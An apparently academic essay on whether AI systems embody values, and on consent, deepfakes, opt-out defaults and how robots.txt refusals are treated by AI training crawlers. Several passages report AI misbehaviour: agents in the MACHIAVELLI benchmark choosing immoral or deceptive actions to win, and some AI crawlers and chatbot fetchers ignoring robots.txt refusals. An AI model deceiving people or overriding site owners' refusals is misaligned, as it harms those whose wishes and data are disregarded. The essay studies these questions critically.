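Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the assumption that all four tests share. They argue that people use "AI" to mean both computational artefacts, such as programs and the machines that run them, and sociotechnical systems, in which programs produce results together with the people who design them, use them and interpret what they do. Values are things that people consider important, and their meaning is always open to reinterpretation. Johnson and Verdicchio do not see how a string of ones and zeros could contain values. In their view, people attribute values to AI systems because of what the whole sociotechnical system does.

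One of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples is a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of advertising on a social network. The researchers placed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, and fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned its advertising space, and advertisements shown to younger women cost more because advertisers were especially keen to reach them. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the code together with the advertisers' behaviour and society's ideas about gender, and was not in the code itself.

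This shows that the code alone does not explain the outcome. The code is still open to criticism, because somebody designed the auction and could have chosen a rule under which job advertisements reached men and women equally. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can help with such problems, but insist that it must involve much more than new code.

Johnson and Verdicchio's other main example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Its designers may have intended it to embody the defence of Israeli lives, while other people see it as a tool of hegemony. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the system would still embody its intended value if Hamas found a tactic that got missiles past it, even though nobody had changed the code.

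Van de Poel can partly answer this. Embodied and realised values can differ, so a dike still embodies safety when an exceptional storm overtops it. But if the new tactic became normal, he would have to say that Iron Dome no longer embodied the value because an enemy had changed its behaviour. B has the same weakness. If users learn to describe the actor instead of naming her, the list stops protecting her, even though the company has not changed it.

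Johnson and Verdicchio prefer the idea of co-production, in which technology and society shape each other, to that of embedding. They note that respect for persons had no connection to medicine until the 1970s, when people came to think it required doctors to obtain informed consent before using patients in experiments. New technology can also change what a value means. After internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, people could apply the word "racist" to a new kind of thing.

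Something similar may be happening to refusal. Nobody could refuse AI portraits before they existed, and once companies offer forms for refusing them, people may come to see filling in a form as the normal way to say no. If so, the list in B records existing refusals and also affects what people recognise as a refusal.

The objection about ones and zeros is weaker than the argument about co-production. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) point out in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that critics of neutrality are speaking figuratively when they say an artefact embodies a value. They mean that its design gives people good reason to expect its effects to accord with that value. A design can do this whether or not ones and zeros can contain values. But the effects depend on the surroundings, so a critic who says that B embodies respect should also say for whom, on whose computers and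 against how determined a user.

### Can a machine represent a value?

Swoboda and Lauwaert make an argument against neutrality that is specific to AI. They start from Pitt's own definition of values as endorsements, which rank some states of affairs above others. Unlike a bridge, which neither ranks nor decides anything, some AI systems choose between options. They argue that if such a system ranks its options by moral desirability and reliably picks the best, it embodies the value that produces the ranking.

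Swoboda and Lauwaert hold that a system embodies a value only if an internal model of morality guides its choices, so good behaviour alone is not enough. A cash machine displays the correct balance, but it does not embody honesty, because it merely follows instructions and contains no representation of honesty. They restrict their argument to artificial agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by interacting with an environment without constant human direction.

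They describe two ways to give an agent such a model. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate language model trained on everyday scenarios labelled as moral or immoral. It scores each of the agent's possible actions for immorality, and a high score makes the agent less likely to choose that action. Smuggling a book out of a shop gets a high score, for example, and putting it back on the shelf gets a low one. The other way is to instruct a language model to be altruistic, not to lie or steal, and so on.

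Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Agents trained only to win often chose immoral actions that helped them progress. An agent with an artificial conscience behaved better on ten of the thirteen kinds of wrongdoing measured, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 did better with moral instructions than without them on everything except deception, where it did slightly worse.

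These results show that designers can make an agent's choices more moral by adding a component that ranks them. Pitt could accept this and keep his position by saying that the people who labelled the scenarios or wrote the instructions did all the endorsing. Swoboda and Lauwaert think it is enough that the internal model plays the role that values play in human decisions, and they do not claim that their agents have consciousness, beliefs or desires. So the dispute is about whether something can have a value without caring about it. Swoboda and Lauwaert also say that if the neutrality thesis were true, it would be conceptually impossible to align AI with human values. This goes too far, because a defender of neutrality can describe alignment as building tools that behave as people want.

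The argument does not apply to the model in A, because an image model that turns a request into a picture does not pursue goals in an environment or rank its options morally. Its lack of a representation of refusal does not mean that it represents disregard. The argument does not apply to the list in B either, because a program that compares names and stops when it finds a match is very similar to the cash machine.

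Other parts of an image service, such as the models that OpenAI uses to check requests and pictures, come closer. A model trained to judge whether a picture would override someone's refusal would work much like an artificial conscience, although it would still be a component that scores requests and not an agent with its own goals. The argument applies most directly to an AI assistant that uses an image generator as a tool. Such an assistant could consider several ways to illustrate an article and rank a portrait of the actor below the others because she has refused.

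Swoboda and Lauwaert also suggest that an image model could embody a value without making decisions. If developers trained it only on data that people had agreed to provide, it would be laden with the value of privacy. They set this case aside because the value relates to the training data, not to the ability to make decisions. For the actor, though, this kind of training might matter more than any artificial conscience, since a model that had learned from no pictures of her could not draw her from her name alone.

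## What is wrong with reproducing someone who has refused?

Consent is the power to make permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who cuts into a patient without her agreement wrongs her, even if the operation goes well, but the same cut is permissible if she agrees. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe consent as a gateway that gives others access to something protected, such as a recording of someone's voice. They add that it can bind people to each other, as a contract does.

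A surgeon who lacks a patient's permission to operate still lacks it after the patient refuses. So the actor's refusal of AI portraits can make a portrait wrong only if making one already required her permission. People often refuse things that do not require their permission. A minister may tell reporters that he does not want to be criticised, but they do not wrong him by criticising him.

A person's refusal still matters because it removes an excuse. If she has said nothing, a fan could perhaps guess that a portrait would flatter her. Once he knows that she has refused, he can no longer assume that. If an actor instead lets a studio copy her face for a film and later withdraws her consent, the finished film does not become wrongful. She takes away permission for further uses, unless she has also promised them, in which case the studio may have a claim against her.

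### A picture that nobody else sees

Most writing about deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or sound of real people, explains what is wrong with them by pointing to harms such as blackmail, humiliation or lost work. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, tests this explanation with a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A woman puts ordinary photographs of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video. Öhman thinks most people would still say the man has done something wrong.

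Öhman's own explanation is that such videos belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick agrees that this makes many deepfakes worse, but thinks a rich white man shown in one would have the same basic complaint. The philosophers Story and Jenkins appeal to a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity. This right explains why spreading a fake is wrong, but a video that nobody sees does not affect how anyone treats the woman. They conclude that it is "not obvious" that making such a video and keeping it private is inherently wrong.

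According to Kirkpatrick, the man usurps the woman's authority over her own image. People have an interest in deciding what others may do with what is theirs, apart from any interest in avoiding harm. A trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner. Kirkpatrick's closest comparison is a forged cheque. Someone owes a creditor £50 and means to pay, but the creditor steals the chequebook, forges a cheque for £50 and cashes it. The right person gets the right amount, yet the creditor has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake similarly takes over a person's position as the author of her own actions.

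The comparison is imperfect because a forged cheque moves money in the debtor's name, whereas a video locked on one computer does nothing in the woman's name. Kirkpatrick answers that forging a signature is wrong even if the bank spots the fake. But a forger normally tries to pass the signature off as real, and the man need not be trying to deceive anyone. Kirkpatrick admits that some people will see the private video as an extension of sexual fantasy, and that he and they have reached a "stalemate". His account explains what is wrong with the video to people who already think it wrong, but gives the others little reason to change their minds.

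Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, starts from a clearer case, in which hidden cameras filmed couples having sex in rented holiday flats. The couples agreed to the sex but not to the filming, so making a sexual image requires separate consent, and distributing it requires further consent. Benn then argues that doctoring a photograph cannot remove this requirement, because there is no sharp line between a photograph and a doctored image. Victorian studios slimmed waists and removed freckles, and phones now apply filters before the picture exists. Benn accepts the sceptic's point that a deepfake, unlike a hidden camera, reveals nothing private and so does not invade anyone's privacy, but replies that losing privacy is itself a wrong only when it happens without consent.

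These arguments are strongest for sexual images, and they lead to different conclusions about the actor's portrait, which we can suppose is fully clothed and flattering. Benn holds that certain contents and uses require consent. Besides pornography, the likely ones include advertising, fake political speeches and illustrating a news story about obesity. A portrait for a fan's wall is none of these. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, judges a deepfake by whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She thinks the person's objection matters most, so the actor's known objection would count heavily against the portrait. The portrait is most clearly wrong on Kirkpatrick's view, because the generator uses the actor's face as raw material without her permission.

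Kirkpatrick has to explain why many other uses of a face need no permission. A customer may show a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, and a hobbyist may paint a celebrity from a published picture. He answers that a painter interprets the subject through his own skill, while a deepfake program processes the subject's biometric data to simulate her presence. This distinction gives odd results when a user asks a generator for a crude cartoon of a minister. The program may draw on photographs of the minister's face, yet the result could look just like the hand-drawn caricature that Kirkpatrick allows. It is hard to see why the minister should have a complaint about one and not the other. De Ruiter's version seems better here, because the right she defends concerns realistic portrayals of a person by others.

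### Face, voice, work and style

Benn distinguishes two ways an image can be "of" someone. It can look like her, so that people can identify her, or it can have a material connection to her, as a photograph does because light from her body produced it. A blurred photograph of someone's feet is therefore still a photograph of her. Resemblance alone may not be enough. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant that happens to trace Winston Churchill's profile in the sand has not depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him.

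A generated portrait of the actor is usually connected to her in both ways, since people recognise her in it and the model learned her face from photographs. This gives her a fairly strong, though not unlimited, claim over her likeness.

Her claim over her voice is at least as strong. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites Leuenberger's argument that a voice is so closely tied to identity that cloning it does more than reproduce a sound. A cloned voice can also make her seem to promise, endorse or confess to something, which a portrait seldom can. Again, it seems to matter little whether the imitator is a program. The singer Tom Waits won a lawsuit against the snack company Frito-Lay, which had hired a man to imitate his voice in an advertisement. Kirkpatrick cites the case to show that people can control whether anyone uses their identity to sell things at all, but it also involved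 an imitator who used his own skill, as a portrait painter does.

A work is separate from its maker's body, so the maker's claim to it must rest on something else, such as the labour that went into it, the income it brings or what the artist meant by it. Keith Haring left one of his last works, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to represent the way AIDS cuts lives short. In late 2023 somebody posted a version completed with generative AI, and many people found it disrespectful to Haring and to others who died of the disease. They objected mainly because completing the picture destroyed its point, rather than because of money.

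A claim to control a style is the weakest of the four. A new landscape in a living painter's style does not depict her, and it may be connected to her paintings through a model trained on millions of other pictures. Benn concedes that a connection can be too slight to require consent, as when a single pixel from someone's photograph supplies the skin colour in a picture of somebody else. Many artists also share a style, and some arrive at it independently. If each could forbid the others to use it, the first to refuse would control what the rest may paint. A painter who objects to imitations often has a stronger complaint, such as that the company copied her works to train the model or that a seller is using her name.

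### What the artists refused

In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, for about an hour each. Only one of the artists lived mainly from art. The researchers recruited them through Reddit and Twitter and asked for positive as well as negative attitudes. Even so, nine of the 15 disliked generative AI and only two liked it, and eight had never used it. When the researchers saw how critical the volunteers were, they decided to investigate why. The interviews therefore help explain why artists refuse, but they cannot show how common refusal is.

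Several interviewees called training on artists' work without permission theft. One fan artist compared it to tracing, or copying another artist's drawing without asking, which is taboo among fan artists. Yet they welcome copying from "bases", templates that artists publish for others to draw over. The copying is similar, but the maker of a base has invited it. About half of the interviewees made fan art or fan fiction, which borrows characters that other people invented, so they can hardly have objected to all imitation.

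Many of the artists were also more tolerant of private use. An embroiderer thought that using AI for one's own purposes was perhaps fine, but was far less comfortable with using it for profit or in ways that put people out of work. In Öhman's case, by contrast, keeping the video private does not seem to excuse it. The artists' fears for their work were largely about losing income and respect, which private use threatens less, whereas a sexual image of someone may wrong her no matter who sees it.

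Permission would not have been enough for some people. Another fan artist said that asking for consent would make the models "a lot more ethical", but worried that people would still use them to make pictures that artists might not want, including ones that demean others. An illustrator deliberately avoided the tools, and the embroiderer felt guilty about having used ChatGPT once. Others objected that AI separates art from the people who make it, or that employers will use it to cut costs.

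These objections to the whole practice concern more than one person's consent can settle. An artist can refuse to let a company use her own drawings, but her refusal cannot make it wrong for another artist to license his. If generative AI is bad for artists in general, it must be for other reasons, and a company does not address those by removing her files.

Some of the artists had also stopped trusting companies to respect a refusal. One, who works in textiles and ceramics, no longer posts art online and said nobody can be certain a company honours an opt-out. The embroiderer had seen writers begin their stories with a request not to scrape them, but doubted this would stop anyone.

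### Can silence license a use?

An artist who believes that companies ignore opt-outs has little reason to file one, so her silence doesn't show that she agrees. Companies that use an opt-out rule still treat silence as permission. People have argued that this can be right in some cases, the best known being organ donation.

In England and Wales, the law treats most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have recorded a refusal. People often call this presumed consent, but some justifications for it do not involve consent.

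Silence can express agreement, but only when people know what their silence will mean and could easily have spoken. Both conditions are met when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, so those present have accepted the proposal. A government can try to meet them by publicising a single national opt-out register. To opt out of image generators, an actor would have to know about every company that has one, and about each company's form. Most people whose faces appear in training data do not know that their silence will be taken as agreement.

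Another justification is that silence is evidence of what people want. If most people would like to donate, a rule that allows taking organs from those who said nothing will match people's wishes more often than one that forbids it. That may be a good reason for the rule, but a correct guess about someone's wishes is not consent. Someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle without asking does not have her consent, even if she would gladly have lent it.

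The need for organs may be great enough to make consent unnecessary when someone dies without recording a decision, because organs save lives and the dead have no further use for them. Neither reason applies to portraits of a living actor. If the generator does not produce her face, the user loses a picture, and he can usually have one of somebody else.

De Ruiter thinks a deepfake can be acceptable without consent if the person's disapproval is not known, foreseeable or probable, provided that it deceives nobody and its maker means no harm. In one of her examples, a husband puts his wife into a clip from a late-night show. He may know her well enough to judge whether she would laugh. A company that serves millions of strangers lacks this knowledge of the people they depict. It might make a rough guess about whether a public figure would disapprove of an ordinary picture, but it has to stop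 guessing once someone has refused.

Silence never gives permission for sexual images. Benn points out that when a patient is unconscious, the person she has nominated may consent to medical treatment on her behalf, but not to sex or pornography. If even a trusted proxy cannot give this permission, nobody can infer it from her silence. Benn also rejects the idea that people give permission by accepting a website's terms, since few users understand what they are accepting and many cannot realistically do without the service.

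European data protection law also does not treat silence as consent. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that consent to the use of personal data must be a "clear affirmative act", and that people may withdraw it at any time. But the law also lets companies process personal data on other grounds, including their legitimate interests. An opt-out rule is therefore best described as allowing use without consent while giving people a chance to object. Such a rule may sometimes be justified, but the company has to justify it by something other than people's silence.

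### Can anyone consent to a generative model?

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, give three reasons for doubting that even explicit consent means much when generative AI is involved.

The scope problem is that people cannot foresee what a model will make from their data. A voice actor who allows a company to use her recordings for audiobooks may have helped build a model that can imitate her delivering hate speech or endorsing a politician. People often do not know that anyone has their data. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web for a facial recognition tool without telling the people in them.

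The temporality problem is that people cannot fully withdraw their consent. Once a model has been trained on a recording, deleting the recording does not remove what the model learned from it. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods, one of which divides the training data into sections so that engineers can retrain only the parts of the model affected by a deletion. But these methods are hard to apply to very large models, and they do not remove imitations already in circulation, which may become training data for other models.

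The autonomy trap is that consent can reduce a person's later freedom. People who share their financial history may help build a system that denies them credit. If someone lets a company imitate her, others may judge her by what the imitation said.

The scope problem is less damaging to consent than it first appears, because the voice actor can permit audiobooks without imagining every possible abuse. Every other use remains forbidden, and the difficulty is making the company and its customers keep to that limit. Consent to training is more troubling, because the finished model can do many things she never discussed. Patients in drug trials also accept risks that nobody can list in advance, but they do so partly because they can leave. The temporality problem removes that safeguard, which is why it matters so much. Either problem might be tolerable alone, but together they make a single,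 permanent permission to train a model very hard to defend.

The autonomy trap is a weaker objection, because a mortgage also limits what people can do later, and we still think people can consent to one. A more serious threat to consent is the lack of a real choice, since people who cannot realistically refuse have not freely agreed, however well they understand the terms. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making users accept data collection across other services and websites as a condition of using the network.

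These problems therefore count mainly against broad, one-off consent. Narrow permission that expires and that people can withdraw would avoid much of the difficulty, and Pistilli and Trevelin ask whether consent could become more dynamic. They also mention a proposal by Catherine Flick, based on work by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, to treat consent as waiving an expectation that others already have to respect. On this view, the expectation protects people until they waive it, so they do not have to anticipate and forbid every misuse.

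All three problems concern giving consent. The actor can say that she wants no portraits of herself without understanding how a model works or predicting what it will produce. She may doubt that the company will comply, but her refusal is still clear.

### Claims that can outweigh a refusal

A stronger claim can outweigh even a clear refusal. Satire and criticism are the plainest cases, because powerful people would happily forbid both. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. De Ruiter describes it as a warning about deepfakes. An objection from Obama would have deserved some weight, but the video showed viewers how it worked and made a point of public importance about political speech. The same defence would not cover a version that hid the trick, or a sexual image of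 a politician that comments on nothing he has done.

Photographers have a strong justification for ignoring refusals when they report news. Benn notes that it is often permissible to photograph war crimes and police violence, and this does not require the perpetrators' consent. But the justification depends on the photograph recording what happened. A generated picture of a police officer hitting a protester is not evidence that he hit anyone, so a news organisation has much less reason to publish it against his wishes.

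Many of the benefits that de Ruiter lists do not require overriding anyone's wishes. Software can restore the voice of someone who has lost it through illness, and a documentary about the persecution of gay people in Chechnya used the technology to disguise its witnesses. These uses show that the technology is not wrong in itself, but they do not justify making a portrait of someone who has refused.

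The argument from learning is harder to assess. Artists have always learned by imitating others, and if a refusal could make this wrong, established artists could shut out beginners. That is a good reason to think that no one may forbid others to imitate a style. Defenders of AI companies can add that a model also learns from examples. But a student who copies paintings acquires a skill, while a company that trains a model acquires a product that can supply imitations to millions of people. Several of the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed worried that artists would lose jobs and income to generative AI. Those effects would matter even if no artist had refused, so they should be considered separately from consent.

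### Refusing after death

If Kirkpatrick and Benn are right that people can be wronged without being harmed, a refusal made in life can still count after death. The dead cannot feel humiliated or lose work, but most people think that breaking a promise to a dying friend wrongs the friend, even though she will never know. A refusal may count for less as time passes. The Dalí museum in Florida greets visitors with an artificial Salvador Dalí, and a historical exhibit of this kind has a better claim to use a long-dead artist's face than an advertiser would have the week after his funeral.

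Usually the dead person left no instructions. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, of which 53 commemorated or imitated dead people, 17 did the same for pets and 23 offered related tools, such as voice cloning. In 53 of the 93 services, the only check on whether the person had agreed was the uploader's word, and in another 12 it was unclear whether there was any check. Information about how to object was missing or vague in 82. A single researcher did most of the coding. The study covered only public pages, so some services may have better procedures than they advertise, but a dead person's sister without an account would see only those pages too.

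Even clear consent may not be enough. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him. He clearly consented, but his wife was unsure whether she would want to use it, and the company could later change the model that speaks in his voice. Joshua Barbeau used old messages to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, on a service called Project December, but there is no public record that she had agreed. In 2024 strangers circulated videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and asked for the videos to be removed.

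Shi and DiFranzo conclude that consent gives someone authority to create such an imitation but does not settle everything that happens to it later. They propose that relatives and others with a connection to the material should have standing to object. The company would have to preserve the disputed material, say who had authorised it and explain its decision, but no relative would get an automatic veto.

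This is sensible if the dead person said nothing, because relatives disagree and have interests of their own. Qiao's father was not passing on a refusal by his son, but he had to live with strangers using his son's face. If the person did refuse, however, her relatives should not be able to overrule her, because the decision to permit the imitation was hers. Shi and DiFranzo cite other scholars who propose an enforceable "do not bot me" clause for this purpose.

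*His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines AI personas that continue a dead expert's work by giving new advice under his name, and the disputes about who may extend or end that role. If a doctor agrees before her death that a program may repeat what she said in her lectures, she has not agreed to let it recommend, in her name, a drug invented after she died.

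## Where in a system is it decided whether a refusal counts?

A refusal affects what a generator produces only if someone who controls part of the system has arranged for it to. Suppose the actor who wants no AI portraits also says so on her website, beside a gallery of photographs, while a company is gathering pictures for a new image generator. Different people could act on her refusal at five stages.

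| Stage | Who chooses | Main options | If nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Whoever runs each website, and whoever runs the crawler (a program that downloads web pages) | Tell crawlers to stay away or let them in; obey the instruction or ignore it | The crawler copies her photographs |
| Training | The developer | Remove her pictures, use only licensed material, or use everything | The model learns her face |
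| Release | The developer | Offer a hosted service, publish the weights, or keep the model private | The model stays private |
| Inference | Whoever runs the model | Block her name, check for permission, or draw anyone | The model draws her |
| Distribution | The user, and the platform where the user posts | Keep the picture private or post it; label it, remove it or leave it | Any picture the user posts stays up |

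The actor controls at most one of the websites that show her face. Newspapers, studios and fans publish many more photographs of her, and whoever runs each site decides whether to let AI companies collect them. Those decisions can change for reasons unrelated to her. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that 484 popular websites dropped their explicit restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers, such as Condé Nast, that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

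A developer can leave her photographs out of the training data if it can find them. But many developers start from collections that other people made, and inherit those people's decisions. Developers can also train new models on the output of older ones, as Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. Her face could then reach a model whose developer never had a photograph of her.

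Release is the only stage at which she is protected if nobody acts, because the model isn't offered to others until somebody decides to offer it. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them can make the choices at inference time that the developer would otherwise have made.

A hosted service can still act on a refusal that arrives after training. This is partly why Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, want companies to check a consent registry when a user makes a request. But their plan also has a permissive default. They treat permission as implicit when users supply original material, such as their own photographs, so a fan's snapshot of the actor at a premiere might pass without a check.

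The actor will probably first hear of a portrait when somebody posts it. By then the developer and the company running the model have made their choices, and a platform can remove the post but not the copies people have saved.

### The argument from defaults

Someone running an image generator may want to stay out of disputes about who may depict whom. The argument from defaults is meant to show that this is impossible:

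1. When a user asks for a picture of a particular person, the system either produces a recognisable likeness or does not.
2. Some of the people whom users ask for have said nothing, so some rule must cover them, even if it is only that the system draws everybody.
3. If the rule allows the picture, the cost of silence falls on people who would have refused. If the rule blocks it, the cost falls on users and on people who would have agreed.
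4. A choice that settles whose interests or claims count is a normative choice.
5. Setting the rule for silent people is therefore a normative choice.

Rules between allowing everything and blocking everything still place a burden on someone when the person pictured has neither agreed nor refused. A company that asks users for proof of permission blocks the picture until they supply it. A company that allows pictures of politicians but not of private citizens treats silence as permission from politicians and as refusal from private citizens, so the burden falls on politicians in the first case and on users in the second.

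The second step is the weakest. People also paint subjects who have said nothing, but a brush manufacturer has not settled anybody's claims by failing to install a check, because nobody knows how to make a brush that recognises its subject. The argument therefore also has to assume that somebody could have set a different rule at a reasonable cost. This is plainly true of a hosted generator, since OpenAI has run its own products under several different rules. It is true of a developer that publishes open weights only until publication, after which only the people who run the copies can set a rule.

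With that assumption added, the argument shows that a company cannot say it took no side if it could have set another rule. It may still have taken the right side, because there may be good reasons to let people draw public figures who have not objected. It may also have taken a side without noticing. If nobody at the company ever thought about people who stay silent, the rule was hardly a choice at first, but keeping it after a complaint clearly is.

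The argument's five steps concern what people do and who bears the burden, so they prove nothing about artefacts. Pitt could accept all five and still deny that the generator embodies a value. To conclude that it does, critics need a separate premise about what it takes for an artefact to embody a value, such as Klenk's claim about affordances.

### What silence costs

An invented example gives an idea of how large the cost can be. Take 1,000 people who would refuse to appear in AI portraits if anyone asked them, and a company that offers an opt-out form:

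- 30% of them hear about the form, which leaves 300.
- Half of those complete it, which leaves 150.
- The system recognises 80% of those when a user asks for them, which leaves 120.

The company protects 120 people, and its generator will draw the other 880. Of these, 700 never heard of the form, 150 heard of it but did not complete it, and 30 did everything the company asked but are still unprotected. Better recognition software could help only those 30. If the company instead doubled the share of people who hear about the form, it would protect 240 people with the same software.

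An opt-in rule has the opposite drawback, because it excludes people who would be happy to appear. If there are another 1,000 such people, and the same percentages hear of the company's register, sign up and get recognised, users can make portraits of 120 of them and the rule excludes the other 880. One of those might be a new comedian who would love his fans to make pictures of him. Hutiri and colleagues, who favour an opt-in rule, acknowledge drawbacks of this kind, noting that famous artists may gain most from a permission system and that many folk songs have no identifiable creator who could give permission.

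Which rule does less harm depends on how many people would refuse or agree, and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that among 10,000 people, 1,000 would refuse and 9,000 would agree, but only 12% of each group record their choice. The opt-out rule exposes 880 people to portraits they do not want, while the opt-in rule excludes 7,920 who would have been willing. The opt-in rule is then better only if exposing one unwilling person is more than nine times as bad as excluding one willing person, which is obviously true for sexual images but may not be for a birthday cartoon of a footballer.

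The example assumes the same percentages for both rules, which is probably unfair to the opt-in rule. A company has a reason to advertise an opt-in register, because everyone who joins gives it more to offer its users, but it has no such reason to advertise an opt-out form. If half of the willing people joined the register, the opt-in rule would exclude 4,500 of them, and the ratio would fall from nine to about five. Excluding a willing person is also easier to correct, because that person can still register later, while someone whose portrait is already circulating cannot get it back.

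### Who sets the default on a website?

There is little evidence about how many people use opt-outs for their likeness, but researchers have studied opt-outs for websites closely. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which engineers first proposed in 1994 to manage automatic crawlers. The owner of a site lists crawlers by name and says which pages each may fetch. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the people who run crawlers have programmed them to obey it. To refuse AI training, an owner has to know the name of every company's training crawler. Newer formats, such as the Content Signals that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, let an owner refuse AI training by anybody with one line.

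In the European Union, the format of a refusal matters legally. A 2019 directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. A crawler that checks only robots.txt will miss a refusal written beside a photo gallery, even if any visitor could easily understand it.

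Many organisations have made this mistake. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, identified 98 sites whose written policies forbade AI training. Only 43 completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, and 18 let in every AI crawler on the researchers' list. FineWeb, a public collection of text for training language models, contained 197,151 pages from 75 sites with such policies. Much like the actor who refused in interviews, these organisations had said no in a place the collectors' software did not check.

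Standards writers have tried to leave others to decide how to treat silence. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) drafts a common format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, a site's preference about AI training can be "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and silence counts as unknown. If several statements conflict, the most restrictive applies. But the draft "takes no position on what default might be assigned" to the unknown cases, and leaves recipients free to ignore any preference. The working group has not agreed on this text and, according to its meeting notes, is not creating any means of enforcement. Leaving the default open is reasonable for a technical standard, but it means that whoever collects the data decides how silence should be treated.

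The company that hosts a website, rather than the site's owner or the collector, very often sets the default for AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. Opt-outs from AI training appeared on only 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones. Most of that difference came from Shoptet, which hosts online shops and refuses AI training on their behalf unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech figure would have been 0.84%.

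When a host switched on an opt-out by default, between 60% and 95% of its sites had it. When owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% of sites had it. Different hosts have different customers, so this comparison alone does not prove that the default caused the gap. But Lawenda also checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the opt-out appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. So many shopkeepers are very unlikely to have independently chosen to opt out within a few weeks.

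Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", because an intermediary sends the signal for its customers. The signal is weak evidence of what the customers want, and nobody has yet asked the shopkeepers whether they know about the setting.

Counts of refusals can be misleading too. Researchers often take their lists of websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use for training. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets onto the list, so its refusal goes uncounted. In Lawenda's random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on Common Crawl's list.

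Artists have stronger reasons than most shopkeepers to refuse, but few of them use the tools either. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 75% of those who hadn't heard of it said they would probably use it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

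The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Squarespace, a popular host, offers a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists hosted there had pressed it. That is far more than the 0.19% Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general, but far below 75%. The survey recruited artists through the researchers' own professional networks, which may have attracted people who were already worried about AI, so some of the gap between 17% and 75% probably comes from comparing different groups. On Carbonmade, a smaller host that refuses two of the main AI training crawlers by default, every artist's site had the refusal in place.

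Some owners deliberately choose not to opt out. Lawenda suggests that small businesses may want AI search tools to find them. Refusing can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. We therefore can't infer from a low opt-out rate how many owners object.

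### Do crawlers obey?

In the invented example, the system recognised 80% of the people who completed the form. For websites, the corresponding figure depends heavily on the type of crawler.

Liu and colleagues set up two websites with robots.txt files that told AI crawlers to stay away, and recorded visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed the file, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler downloaded the file and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User, the program that opens web pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without downloading the file.

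Other programs fetch a page because a chatbot user has asked about it. When the researchers prompted such visits, the fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed the file. The results were much worse for the 23 fetchers they tested that other companies run for ChatGPT add-ons. Twenty never checked the file, and only one read and obeyed it.

Cui and colleagues got a different result for ChatGPT's own fetcher. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on their own server that robots.txt disallowed. The server logged a request for robots.txt and, within the same second, one for the forbidden page. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that the fetcher followed robots.txt. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed that commitment in December 2025 and now says robots.txt may not apply, because the user started the request. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes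 the same view, while Anthropic says all its crawlers obey robots.txt.

The companies disagree about whether a site's refusal covers a visit made on behalf of a single reader. OpenAI's position that it doesn't is defensible, since the reader could have opened the page in an ordinary browser. But a company that takes this position is reinterpreting the refusal without asking site owners who thought it covered such visits.

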